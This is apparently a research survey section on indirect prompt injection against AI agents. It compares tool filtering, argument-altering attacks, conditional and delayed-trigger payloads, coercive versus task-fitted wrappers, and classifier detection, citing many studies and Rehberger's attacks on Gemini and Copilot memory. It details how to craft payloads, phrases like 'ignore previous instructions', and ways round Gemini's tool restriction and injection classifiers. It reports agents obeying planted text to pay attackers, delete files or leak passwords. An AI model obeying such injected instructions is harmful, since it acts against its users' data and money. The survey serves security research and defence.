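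Recent work mostly keeps this assumption. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker see the user's instruction, the agent's public role and a description of the tool to be misused. It allows the attacker only one attempt per case, with no feedback, which seems close to conditions on the open web.

Testing this way keeps impossible attacks from making an agent look more resistant than it is. For this reason, Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, built test software that won't run if an attacker's goal depends on a tool the agent lacks. But the rule also removes the failures that an attacker who doesn't know the tools would run into, so the resulting rates correspond to the 5% in the example above, not the 3%.

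### What happens when the tool is missing

The best evidence on how much the tools matter comes from the tool filter, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on GPT-4o. Before the model sees any outside content, it reads the user's request and selects the tools it will need, and it has only those tools for the rest of the task. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent may keep the tool for reading email and lose the one for sending it.

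With the filter, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a similar figure, 6.84%, compared with 57.69% for GPT-4o with no defence, so the filter stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that would have succeeded. It worked because many user tasks in AgentDojo only involve reading, while the attacker's goal involves sending or changing something. The filter doesn't train the model to recognise injections or remove them from what the model reads.

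In 17% of the test cases, the user's own task already needed every tool the attack required, so the filter could not help. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, the success rate within them would be

7.5 / 17 ≈ 44%

That is not far below the rate without a defence, as one would expect if the filter worked only by removing tools. This check is rough because Debenedetti and colleagues do not say which cases the successes came from, and the model may sometimes have kept more tools than it needed.

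For an attacker who doesn't know the agent's tools, a tool that has been filtered out is much like one the developer never provided. However, the filter picks tools to suit each task, while many real agents keep the same set for every task. The attacker's chances depend partly on this difference, because an assistant with permanent access to email, files and payments can act on many more goals than one that receives two tools for each job.

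Filtering tools can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In the figures from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 83% of user tasks with all its tools and 73% with the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the filter fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance because the result of one call determines the next step. They also warn that if a user gives the agent several tasks in a row, an attacker could write a payload that instructs the agent to wait for a task that makes the tools needed for the attack available.

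### Altering a call the user wanted

In the 17% of cases where the filter could not help, the attacker's goal required only the tools needed for the user's task. For example, paying a bill and paying the attacker both require a transfer tool. The attacker may want an extra call to that tool, or only a change to the call the agent would have made anyway.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that an injection can affect which tool the model selects, the values it passes to the tool, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. He et al. call attacks control-flow-based if they need extra tools, and data-flow-based if they only alter the arguments of permitted calls.

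In one example, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The user lets the page's language determine which of the two gets the message, but doesn't let the page's content add other recipients. Text planted on the page could still make the agent write to Carol instead. The agent would use the email tool to send one message, as expected, and only the recipient would be wrong. A defence that checks which tools the agent uses won't detect this, and the user may not notice it either.

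This kind of attack suits someone who doesn't know the tools, since any agent about to make the call must have a tool for it and will fill in every argument except the one the attacker wants to change. But it only works if the user's task leads the agent to make that call. Suppose 60% of the agents reading a page can send email, but only 10% are going to send one as part of their task. A payload that alters the message has a sixth as many chances as one that asks for a new email, so it must succeed six times as often per chance to do equally well. Altering a call is therefore probably the worse choice on a forum page, but it may be the better one on an invoice, because many of the agents that open an invoice will be about to pay it.

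Sometimes the user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file. Anyone who can edit the file can then add an item, without any text to persuade the agent to follow it. He et al. exclude this case from their defence's scope because the user has authorised the agent to do whatever the file lists. The attack still works only if the agent has the tools to carry out the added item.

Attacks through permitted tools are also easy to miscount. A test that records success whenever the agent uses the attacker's target tool will count calls the agent made for its legitimate task. Shaw, an independent researcher, rescored 258 recorded attack runs, first by the tool's name and then by the arguments in the call. The success rate was 21.7% by name and 1.2% by arguments. In the 53 runs that counted as successes only by name, the agent had used the tool without doing what the attacker wanted.

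The test with corrected scoring is demanding for attackers, although Shaw assumes they know the tools' names. It has only 43 attack scenarios and five tools. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, with no added defence, carried out one of the 43 attacks. The payloads were fixed in advance, and Shaw cautions against treating a low success rate on such payloads as evidence of robustness.

### When the request is unknown but the agent is familiar

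Xie and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the attacker knows the agent well but doesn't know what the user will ask. Their attack, QueryIPI, relies on a coding agent's internal prompt (the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the built-in tools), which stays the same whatever the user requests. Some internal prompts are public because the agent is open source, and others have leaked.

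The researchers used leaked prompts to simulate five commercial coding agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacker tried to make each agent run a malicious command. For each agent, the researchers tested ten commands with ten user requests apiece. Payloads succeeded in an average of 70% of cases when tuned on two sample requests, 82% when tuned on four, and 87% when tuned on eight. The best earlier method, a handwritten payload for coding agents, succeeded in 50%. Wrappers from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which the researchers had moved into an unfamiliar position, succeeded in 2% and 0% respectively.

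Without the internal prompt, the average for payloads tuned on two requests dropped from 70% to 20%.

| Coding agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompt | Exact internal prompt | Real product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% | 63% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% | 34% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% | 72% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% | 50% |

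The first three columns show results for simulated agents, with payloads tuned on two requests. The last column shows results for the actual products, with payloads tuned on eight requests, so it should be compared with the 87% average in simulation.

On average, attacks written with a related prompt from a public collection worked as well as those written with the agent's exact internal prompt. An attacker who targets a popular product may therefore know enough about its tools without inside access. Attacks written without a prompt were much less successful on four of the five agents, but this can't all be due to unknown tools, because the internal prompt also contains the developer's rules about what the agent should refuse or check with the user. Those rules may be why knowing the prompt helped so much, while knowing a tool's exact name didn't help attackers on GPT-4o.

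QueryIPI also needs access that most attackers who plant text don't have. The attacker must first get a tool of their own into the agent's set, for instance by giving it a name that resembles a trusted package. The payload is that tool's description, which the agent receives with every request, whereas a payload on a web page does nothing until an agent opens the page. Every agent in the test also had the means to carry out the attacker's goal. The 87% therefore measures what an attacker can do without knowing the request when the payload is sure to reach the agent and the agent has the tools it needs. Even under those conditions, the same method reached only 50% on the products themselves.

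## Instructions that apply only if a condition holds

An attacker who doesn't know a fact about an agent can write an instruction that depends on that fact and leave the agent to check it. Whoever wrote the library note in the earlier example did not know whether the agents reading the page could send messages. They could have asked each agent to send a greeting if it was able to, and otherwise to add a friendly line at the end of the summary. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction conditional if it requests an action only when a stated condition holds. The condition may already hold when the agent reads the text, or it may become true later in the conversation.

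Chang and colleagues examined six publicly documented attacks on real systems and nine benchmarks. Two of the six attacks were conditional, but most of the benchmarks consist mainly of unconditional attacks, so benchmark results provide little evidence of how well conditions work.

### What a condition can test

| The condition concerns | What the attacker no longer needs to know | What the model must judge |
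|---|---|---|
| Whether the reader is an AI | Whether a person or a program will read the text | What it is |
| The product or the user | Which agent will read the text, and for whom | Its product name, or the user's name or job |
| The tools | What the agent can do | Whether any of its tools could carry out the action |
| A later event | What the user will say or ask for, and when | Whether a later message counts as the event |

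Some websites contain instructions that apply only if the reader is an AI. This condition is the easiest to judge, but every agent satisfies it, so it separates agents from human visitors without helping the attacker fit a goal to a particular agent.

A condition about the user or product works only if the agent's context contains the relevant fact. An office assistant may have the user's name and job title in its context, while an agent that only browses the web may have neither.

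Models can usually check a condition such as "if you have an email tool", because the tool descriptions are in the context. But the condition often adds nothing, since an agent without an email tool can't send an email anyway. It becomes useful when the payload also includes an alternative for agents without the tool.

An instruction that depends on a later event is harder to make effective, because it has to remain available until then and the model has to apply it after doing other work. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests delayed instructions placed in the current session, the agent's long-term memory, and its skills, which are saved instructions the agent can load for certain jobs. An instruction that stays only in the current session is lost when the user starts a new session.

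A condition can also concern the user's current request. Chang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet cell containing an instruction that applied when the user asked about a particular customer, and that made a command-line assistant collect data from other rows. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will request can use such a condition to limit the attack to requests that suit it.

### Choosing a user or a product

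*Who Am I?*, an Embrace The Red blog post shared by Willison (2024), describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's test of instructions that depend on the user's identity. He used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that had the user's name, job title and manager in its context. Rehberger sent three people the same email, containing a biography of Albert Einstein and a different instruction for each named recipient. When they analysed the email with Copilot, it followed the right instruction in each case. One recipient got a greeting from a fake persona, another a message denying access, and the third a summary that named the wrong university.

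Rehberger's demonstration used three recipients whose names the attacker knew, and the instructions only changed Copilot's answers. He writes that conditions on a job title or a type of request also work, but gives no results for them. Microsoft replied that the issue did not require immediate servicing.

Conditions on names probably help an attacker choose a victim more than they raise the success rate, since correct names added little in the AgentDojo tests. A condition might keep a wrong name from lowering the success rate, but neither test included conditional wording.

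Rehberger later applied the idea to products. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a proof of concept in which one payload was meant to work on several coding agents. According to heise online's *39C3*, which reports on his conference talk, the agents needed different exploits, so he put a condition in front of each exploit. He still had to find a flaw in each product beforehand, but he didn't have to know which product would open the text. Vendors have since fixed these flaws.

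### Delaying an action until the user replies

In November 2023, Rehberger found that Google's Gemini assistant, then called Bard, restricted its tools after reading outside content. For the rest of that turn, it would still search for flights or hotels but would not open the user's emails or documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how he got around this with an email whose instruction applied to the user's next request. The restriction no longer applied when the user sent another message, so Gemini searched the user's files and displayed a document.

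The document appeared in the user's own chat, and Google had already blocked a known way to send such data to an attacker. Rehberger reported the behaviour that month, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger used a similar delay to plant false facts in Gemini's long-term memory. A document made Gemini end its summary with a question to the user, and answering either yes or no met the condition for saving the facts. The attacker did not have to predict the conversation, because the payload prompted the reply that triggered it. Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, and the OECD's entry on it, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, is dated 11 February 2025. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low.

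Microsoft 365 Copilot had the same weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes a document that made Copilot store a lasting instruction once the user answered a question. That instruction could then leak passwords the user entered in later conversations. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and closed the route for leaking data in March 2026. Copilot in Outlook had no memory feature when Rehberger last checked, so this payload could not have planted a lasting instruction there, whatever condition it used.

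Google has also blocked the original form of the attack on Gemini. It failed every time SafeBreach, a security company, tried it on Gemini's voice assistant. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a variant that got past the new check. The company reported the variant in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier stopped it.

### Waiting for the right tools

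A payload that waits could also help an attacker who doesn't know the agent's tools, if those tools change from task to task, as they do under AgentDojo's tool filter. Debenedetti and colleagues warn of such a payload, which works only if the user sets several tasks in one session without clearing the context. They did not test it, because AgentDojo had no such sessions.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of what waiting could gain. If each task in a session independently had a 17% chance of needing every tool the attack requires, the share in AgentDojo's cases, the probability that at least one of n tasks would bring the tools is

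1 − 0.83ⁿ

If tasks are independent, the chance that at least one meets the condition is 17% for one task and about 61% for five. Real requests in one session tend to resemble each other, so the chance would often grow more slowly. The model must also still act on the instruction when a matching task arrives. If the agent has the same tools for every task, waiting for a later task won't help an injection that needs a tool the agent lacks.

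### One text for many agents

Conditions let an attacker who can plant only one text include an instruction for each kind of agent that might read it. For example, the text can give one goal to agents that can send email and another to agents that can only browse. In principle, the agent then selects the instruction that applies to it, which the attacker could not do in advance.

How much this gains depends on the alternatives. A condition on having an email tool would leave the result of the earlier example unchanged, at 3% of readers (60% had the tool, and 5% of those complied). Suppose the attacker adds a second goal that another 30% of the agents can carry out. If compliance stays the same, the payload now succeeds on

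(0.60 + 0.30) × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%

But the added text may make agents less likely to comply. If compliance falls from 5% to 3%, the total is 2.7%, and the attacker would do better with the shorter payload. The second goal helps only if compliance stays above about 3.3% and the attacker values that goal as much as the first. The calculation also assumes that every model picks the right instruction.

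### Conditional wording against direct orders

The best controlled comparison is in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which covers conditions met by later events. The paper uses 896 pairs of payloads written for AgentDojo. Both payloads in a pair had the same goal and sat in the same document, but one ordered the action directly and the other made it depend on something the user would say later. In each run, the agent first read the payload while doing a harmless task, and the user then sent a second message containing the trigger, such as "thanks". Agents given the direct order received the same second message, so the conditional payload did not benefit from an extra turn.

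| Model | Direct order | Conditional | Conditional, acted before the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

On average, the conditional payloads succeeded in 16.5% of runs and the direct orders in 2.4%. The direct orders never succeeded in the second turn on any model.

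Six of the seven models rarely or never acted before the trigger, so they seem to have judged these simple conditions well. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, where more than half of the successes came in the first turn, before the condition held. This error doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the action carried out, but it would spoil an attack meant for one user or one moment.

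Success depended heavily on the kind of trigger. On Grok-4.20, payloads triggered by a conversational closing such as "thanks" or "bye" succeeded in 59.6% of runs, compared with 19.3% for those triggered by verbs for agent actions. Closings are easy to anticipate but unrelated to the agent's task or tools. A payload meant to activate on a particular kind of request would need a trigger closer to the action verbs. Those verbs worked less well than closings on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where both rates were under 3%.

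The test favoured the conditional payloads. The trigger always arrived, whereas a real user may close the chat without saying thanks. If a conditional payload does nothing without its trigger, the average rates imply that the trigger must appear in at least 15% of conversations (2.4/16.5) for the payload to succeed as often as a direct order. The test also used plain direct orders, and a better wrapper might have narrowed the gap.

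Szczepaniak and colleagues scored attacks more loosely than AgentDojo does. They counted a success when the agent made a valid call to the tool that the attacker's goal required, without checking that every argument matched what the attacker wanted, so some of the counted actions may have been useless to an attacker. Ordinary use of the same tool probably doesn't explain the result, because the agents given direct orders received the same second message and made no such calls.

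In a smaller test on real products, the researchers used a stricter measure for coding agents, counting an attack as successful only if planted sensitive data reached their server. They planted payloads in a file in a software repository, asked each of eight agents to read the files, and then sent a message with the trigger. They also tested Google Assistant, where the goals were actions such as deleting calendar events. Across the nine products, conditional payloads succeeded in 43 to 83% of trials and direct orders in at most 3%. There were only 30 trials of each kind per product, so the 43% could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 61%, but the gap between conditional payloads and direct orders is still too large to put down to chance. Several of the coding agents ran on small, fast models.

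Delay may explain much of the advantage. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, carried out none of the actions in the first turn but 11.8% of the conditional ones after the trigger. Szczepaniak and colleagues say this happens because the planted text has become part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy. Rehberger often has the assistant repeat the planted instruction in its own answer, which he says makes the later action more likely.

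Conditional text isn't necessarily easier to detect, even when it is longer. Chang and colleagues point out that some defences test suspicious content on a stand-in task, where a payload stays inactive if its condition does not hold. Existing classifiers also missed many of the payloads that Szczepaniak and colleagues wrote. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the best of three classifiers caught about half of the payloads by one of the paper's figures and 18.8% by another.

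That advantage may not last once developers look for conditional wording. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained a detector on such payloads, and it cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless text. But the training and test payloads came from the same generator, and the researchers caution that the detector is not hardened against attackers who adapt to it. These figures also do not show whether a person would notice the text. In the attack on Gemini's memory, any user who read the summary to the end could see the planted condition.

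Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test conditions on the user's identity, the workflow or the date. Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 of AgentDojo's office cases to give them new properties, and found attacks that succeeded where the originals had failed. They varied more than conditionality, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding a condition. There appears to be no controlled comparison for conditions on the product, the user or the tools, which an attacker would need to make one text work against many agents.

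An experiment could settle this by assigning tools, users and product names to agents at random and planting four versions of each payload:

- a direct order
- the same order with a condition that already holds
- the same order with a condition that does not hold
- a direct order padded to the length of the conditional ones

Comparing the padded order with the true condition would separate the effect of conditional wording from that of length, without any delay. Comparing the true and false conditions would show how well models judge whether a condition holds. Adding payloads with a separate goal for each set of tools would test whether one text can work against many agents, provided the success rate also counts agents that have no suitable tool.

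## Claims of authority and urgency against wording that fits the task

A condition determines when an instruction applies, but the rest of the wrapper still has to make the agent act on it. Hofer and colleagues sort the wrappers from their automated search into two kinds. Coercive wrappers claim authority or urgency to displace the user's task. Exploitative wrappers present the attacker's goal as part of that task, or as a step it requires. An attacker can write a coercive wrapper without knowing the task, but writing an exploitative one seems to require some idea of what the agent is doing. If newer models resist only the coercive kind, not knowing the task will be a growing disadvantage for attackers.

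### How the two kinds work

A coercive version of the library note from the earlier example would be an order, supposedly from the administrator of the agent's system, to send the greeting before doing anything else. An exploitative version would be a line among the opening hours stating that visitors confirm the day's hours by sending "hello" to the front desk. The order could go on any page, but the line about confirming the hours suits only an agent whose user wants to know about the library.

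| Form | What the text claims | What the attacker must know about the task |
|---|---|---|
| System notice or administrator's order (coercive) | Someone with more authority than the user has issued a new instruction | Nothing |
| False end of context (coercive) | The document is over, or the user's task is complete, and a new instruction follows | Nothing |
| Machine-readable metadata (coercive) | Software has to execute this part of the page | Nothing |
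| Urgency or distress (coercive) | Something bad will happen unless the agent acts at once | Nothing |
| Ordinary content (exploitative) | The action is one of the details such a document normally contains | What kind of document the agent expects |
| Prerequisite (exploitative) | The user's task can't continue until the agent takes the action | Roughly what the agent is trying to do |

Most of these forms come from Hofer and colleagues. The false "task complete" signal and the appeal to distress are in *AttackEval* (2026), a study of how well different injections work. The study links the appeal to distress to models' training to be helpful.

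Coercive wrappers combine several techniques. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify injections by what they try to change in the model's handling of the text. A fake system message changes where the instruction appears to come from, and a deadline changes the reason to comply. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions, labelled thousands of them, and found that attacks usually combine several techniques. An experiment that compares whole payloads therefore can't show whether the authority, the urgency or something else caused a difference in results. A payload can also be both coercive and exploitative, for example by attaching a false deadline to a step that fits the task.

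### Comparisons of wording from 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues tested four wordings of the same goals on GPT-4o: an order to ignore previous instructions, the wording from InjecAgent, a bare to-do item, and the "Important message" wrapper from their tests with names. "Important message" clearly beat the other three. Choosing the best wording for each case raised the success rate by another 10%, so one of the other wordings must sometimes have worked where "Important message" failed.

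The extra 10% comes from counting a case as a success if any of the four wrappers worked. That gives the attacker four tries instead of one, and an attacker with one try could not have known in advance which wrapper would work. The comparison also doesn't show why "Important message" did best. That wrapper claims the user's authority, but it also crudely presents the attacker's goal as a prerequisite by saying it has to come before the original task.

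InjecAgent offers a cleaner comparison because Zhan and colleagues kept each attacker's instruction the same and only added a fixed sentence before it. That sentence marked the instruction as important and told the agent to ignore everything that came before. In the table, the "prompted" agents used the ReAct format, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the other two to call tools.

| Agent | Plain instruction | Reinforced instruction |
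|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 16.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| Claude-2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 7.1% |

Claude-2 was the only agent in the main results on which the extra sentence backfired. Many attacks that had succeeded on it with plain wording failed once the sentence was added. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such a sentence makes an agent more likely to comply but also alerts it to the attack. To check this, they searched the agents' answers for words such as "privacy" and "permission", which suggest that the agent noticed a risk. Those words were more common when the sentence was added, and Claude-2 used them especially often.

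Both comparisons are dated, since developers replaced these models long ago. But the Claude-2 result was an early sign that a well-known way of strengthening an injection can weaken it.

### What worked on GPT-5

In 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a frontier model, GPT-5. On Qwen3-4B, a general claim of authority often worked at the first attempt, and the search for a working injection ended after one or two candidates. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims and carried on with the user's task.

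The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted the agent's task. In one case, the user had asked the agent to read a bill, and the payload looked like the payment instructions that bills normally contain, with the attacker's account number and a limit on each transfer. GPT-5 flagged the account number as looking non-standard and requested confirmation, but still included the details in its plan. In another case, the user wanted a new calendar event. The payload claimed that the calendar could not be changed until the agent deleted a certain file, and GPT-5 complied.

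Injections often fail against GPT-5 because it asks the user for more details. This hampers exploitative wrappers as well as coercive ones, since a user who has to confirm an unfamiliar account number may well notice that something is wrong.

Hofer and colleagues drew this contrast from reading the payloads. They don't report how many of the successes on GPT-5 were exploitative, or how often each kind failed, so the contrast is plausible but unmeasured.

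### Why ignorance might cost more against stronger models

These observations suggest an argument about where generic payloads are heading:

1. Stronger models ignore text that claims the authority to override the user's task.
2. Whatever still works on them must therefore make the attacker's goal fit the task.
3. An attacker can't make a goal fit the task without knowing the task.
4. Generic payloads will therefore lose ground to tailored ones as models improve.

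Task-agnostic and tailored payloads succeeded at nearly the same rate on GPT-5, which counts against this argument. If an attacker had to know the exact request to get past GPT-5, the tailored payloads should have succeeded much more often.

One explanation is that a payload can fit a kind of work without fitting a particular request. The false payment details would suit many agents that open bills, and the claim about the locked calendar would suit any agent about to edit a calendar. The model that wrote the task-agnostic payloads could aim for this kind of fit, and the payloads' failure in the unfamiliar travel agency is consistent with this explanation.

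Equal success rates also don't mean that knowing the task is worthless. An attacker who knows the task can always use the general payload anyway. If Pᵢ(x) is the probability that text x succeeds on task i, and g is the best general payload, then

maxₓ Pᵢ(x) ≥ Pᵢ(g)

The best possible tailored payload is at least as good as the general one on every task. The near-tie shows that this search gained nothing from the extra knowledge, but a more skilful attacker might gain a lot.

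Even if override claims fail, it also doesn't follow that the injected goal must fit the task, because attackers have other options, such as delay. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, Grok-4.20 often carried out instructions set to take effect after a closing such as "thanks", which has nothing to do with the task.

### Do stronger models ignore authority and urgency?

Few studies vary only the claim of authority or urgency, and their results are mixed. The smallest, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini on the same 20 goals in four wordings. Claims of authority succeeded in 60% of trials, an appeal to completeness ("for a complete response, also…") in 55%, a new role for the agent in 75%, and a plain request in 25%. With 20 trials per wording, none of the other wordings differed significantly from the claim of authority,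 though the difference for the plain request came close (p = 0.054). The appeal to completeness worked about as well as the claim of authority, so even on this weak model there is no clear evidence that authority has a special effect.

Rashidi also ran the authority wording on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it never succeeded. However, in 9 of the 20 trials with the payload in the first tool's output, the agent called no tools and so never received the payload. The other 11 trials are better evidence of resistance, but 11 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

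In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested the parts of InjecAgent's sentence separately, using 510 InjecAgent cases on Jev, a model that picks an action from a fixed list instead of writing text. With the plain request, Jev picked the attacker's action in 51 of 2,550 calls (2.0%). Marking the request as important made little difference (56 calls). With the order to ignore previous instructions, Jev never picked the attacker's action. InjecAgent's sentence had doubled the success rate on GPT-4 in 2024, but Jev is a different sort of model, so this result doesn't prove that the phrase now makes attacks on agents in general less successful.

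Urgency can still appear to work very well on agents built on language models. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tests an attack that tries to make a GPT-4o agent call a logging tool. A firm statement that the agent must use the tool succeeded 12.4% of the time. The best of several variants with added pressure, which used urgency, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Each variant had only three payloads, so choosing the best one probably overstates the benefit.

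A larger test suggests that explicit wording matters more than urgency. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant entries in an agent's long-term memory, with 120 trials of each wording on each model.

| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
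| Written as a note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

On GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save a note succeeded as often as urgent wording (97.5%), and on Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded more often, so the GPT-5.4 result doesn't refute the idea that stronger models ignore urgency. Wording that never clearly asked for anything failed on all three models. Saving a note is a routine action for assistants, so these rates don't carry over to payments or deletions.

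Models from different developers can also react in opposite ways. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers added prompt injection to scams aimed at agents. One of their measures of vulnerability rose from 18.1% to 68.8% on GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% on GPT-6, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% on Claude Opus 4.6. They think Opus detected the injections and became more cautious about the whole scam, much the same explanation Zhan and colleagues gave for Claude-2. Some of the added injections may not have been coercive, so this is only indirect evidence about authority and urgency.

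These results support only a weaker version of the argument. Telling a model to ignore its instructions has become a poor tactic on some models, and on a few it helps the defender. A model's strength doesn't predict well how it will react to other kinds of pressure.

### Does the attacker's goal have to fit the task?

Ordinary requests can succeed where obvious attacks fail. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that company policy had already authorised the user's assistant to reply, while in the other it made a neutral request, such as mentioning that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied to either email.

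Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the claim added only about four percentage points. The same model sent nothing in response to about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. The two tests are not closely comparable, because the agent in the contest test also had instructions to flag suspicious content, and confirming receipt of a contract is a much milder action than most attackers want. Still, the difference suggests that a request is more likely to succeed if it looks like normal business.

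Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested how well this works for a well-prepared attacker. They simulated 56 company systems and gave coding agents ordinary office work in them, such as settling travel expenses. While looking for help online, the agent found a website run by the attacker. The site gave five pieces of correct advice, each of which the agent could check, and then presented a harmful action as a required step. The agent could complete every task safely without that step. The researchers checked the simulated server to see whether the action had happened, and counted a system as compromised if either of two attempts succeeded.

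| Attack | Codex with GPT-5.5 | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent's wording | 16.1% | 21.4% |
| AgentDojo's wording | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Fitted to the task, no earlier help | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Fitted to the task, after five pieces of help | 85.7% | 67.9% |

The old templates still worked on GPT-5.5 in eight or nine of the 56 systems, so even a recent model doesn't always ignore them. The conditions strongly favored the templates, though, because they appeared on a relevant website and the harmful action inside them suited the system the agent was using.

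Most of the increase to 85.7% on Codex came from the five earlier pieces of advice rather than from fitting the wording to the task. Without the advice, the fitted page compromised 14 of the 56 systems, only five or six more than the templates did, and that difference could be chance. But the advice was not enough on its own. When Xu and colleagues put it in front of EIA, an attack that adapts its text to the surrounding page, EIA's success rate on Codex rose only from 23.2% to 32.1%.

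Xu and colleagues removed one element of the fitted attack at a time, leaving the rest in place, and found that claims of authority and urgency mattered a great deal.

| Element removed | Codex with GPT-5.5 | ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Claims about official rules | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| The promise of a quicker route | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Warnings of what the user would lose | 18.0% | 43.0% |
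| Deadlines | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| Official-looking branding | 29.0% | 43.0% |

On Codex, the five drops add up to more than 300 percentage points, although there were only 85.7 to lose, so the elements must depend on each other. None of the drops shows what an element would achieve by itself. GPT-5.5 still responded to some claims of authority and urgency. It ignored most orders to abandon its task, but it often accepted a supposed rule or deadline that seemed to belong to the task.

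### How much an attacker must know

An attacker could not have written the site in this experiment without knowing something about the agent's task and tools. Xu and colleagues list five things the attacker must work out beforehand: how the task normally proceeds, what the agent will search for, a real but optional feature of the system, a claim the agent can't check, and an authority it will trust. Someone who knows a widely used business product could probably work out all five without knowing any particular user, but someone posting a comment on a public forum could work out few of them.

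An attacker who doesn't know the agent's task or tools can still make an injection fit somewhat better, with little effort, by choosing where to put it. InjecAgent found that attacks succeeded more often in places that can hold almost any content, such as the text of a tweet, than in restricted ones, such as the name of a calendar event. It suggests that instructions blend in more easily where readers expect anything. Success was also more closely associated with the combination of user request and injection location, which InjecAgent varies together, than with the attacker's goal. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the combination scored 0.28 and the goal 0.18 for attacks that harm the user directly. For data theft, the figures were 0.31 and 0.20.

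The experiment by Xu and colleagues also allows a rough test of whether knowledge matters more against stronger models. With the full attack, the fitted site did about 5.6 times as well as the average of the two templates on Codex and 3.3 times as well on ZCode, which is the expected pattern if GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. Without the earlier help, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.8, and the pattern disappears. The wider gap on Codex therefore depends on how the agent responds to a source that has been useful, not on fit alone.

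Newer models aren't always harder to fool. The full attack succeeded on 25.0% of the systems with GLM-5.1 and 67.9% of those with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues think that the newer model is more inclined to complete tasks, while GLM-5.1 checks more and refuses more often. "Flash" usually denotes a faster, cheaper version, so the newer model may not be the stronger one.

The argument is therefore more convincing when it concerns the kind of work an agent does rather than the user's exact request. An attacker who knows that an agent handles bills already knows much of what is needed to write a payload that fits its task. If the attacker can't even guess the kind of work, they have to rely on coercive wording, which has become less reliable, or on tricks such as delay. No experiment has yet measured this disadvantage by testing fitted and unfitted payloads on a series of increasingly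 capable models.

### Filters that look for override language

Hofer and colleagues point out that a filter could in principle catch coercive wrappers by looking for phrases that try to override the agent's task. Exploitative wrappers have no such phrases because they look like the bills and notices that the agent is supposed to read.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used their paired emails to test Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that detect injections. They measured how often each classifier gave a higher risk score to an email that claimed authority than to a neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5, so the classifiers barely react to a false claim of authorisation. The test doesn't measure how many real attacks they miss, because the neutral emails also contained requests, and some claims of authorisation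 in real emails are true.

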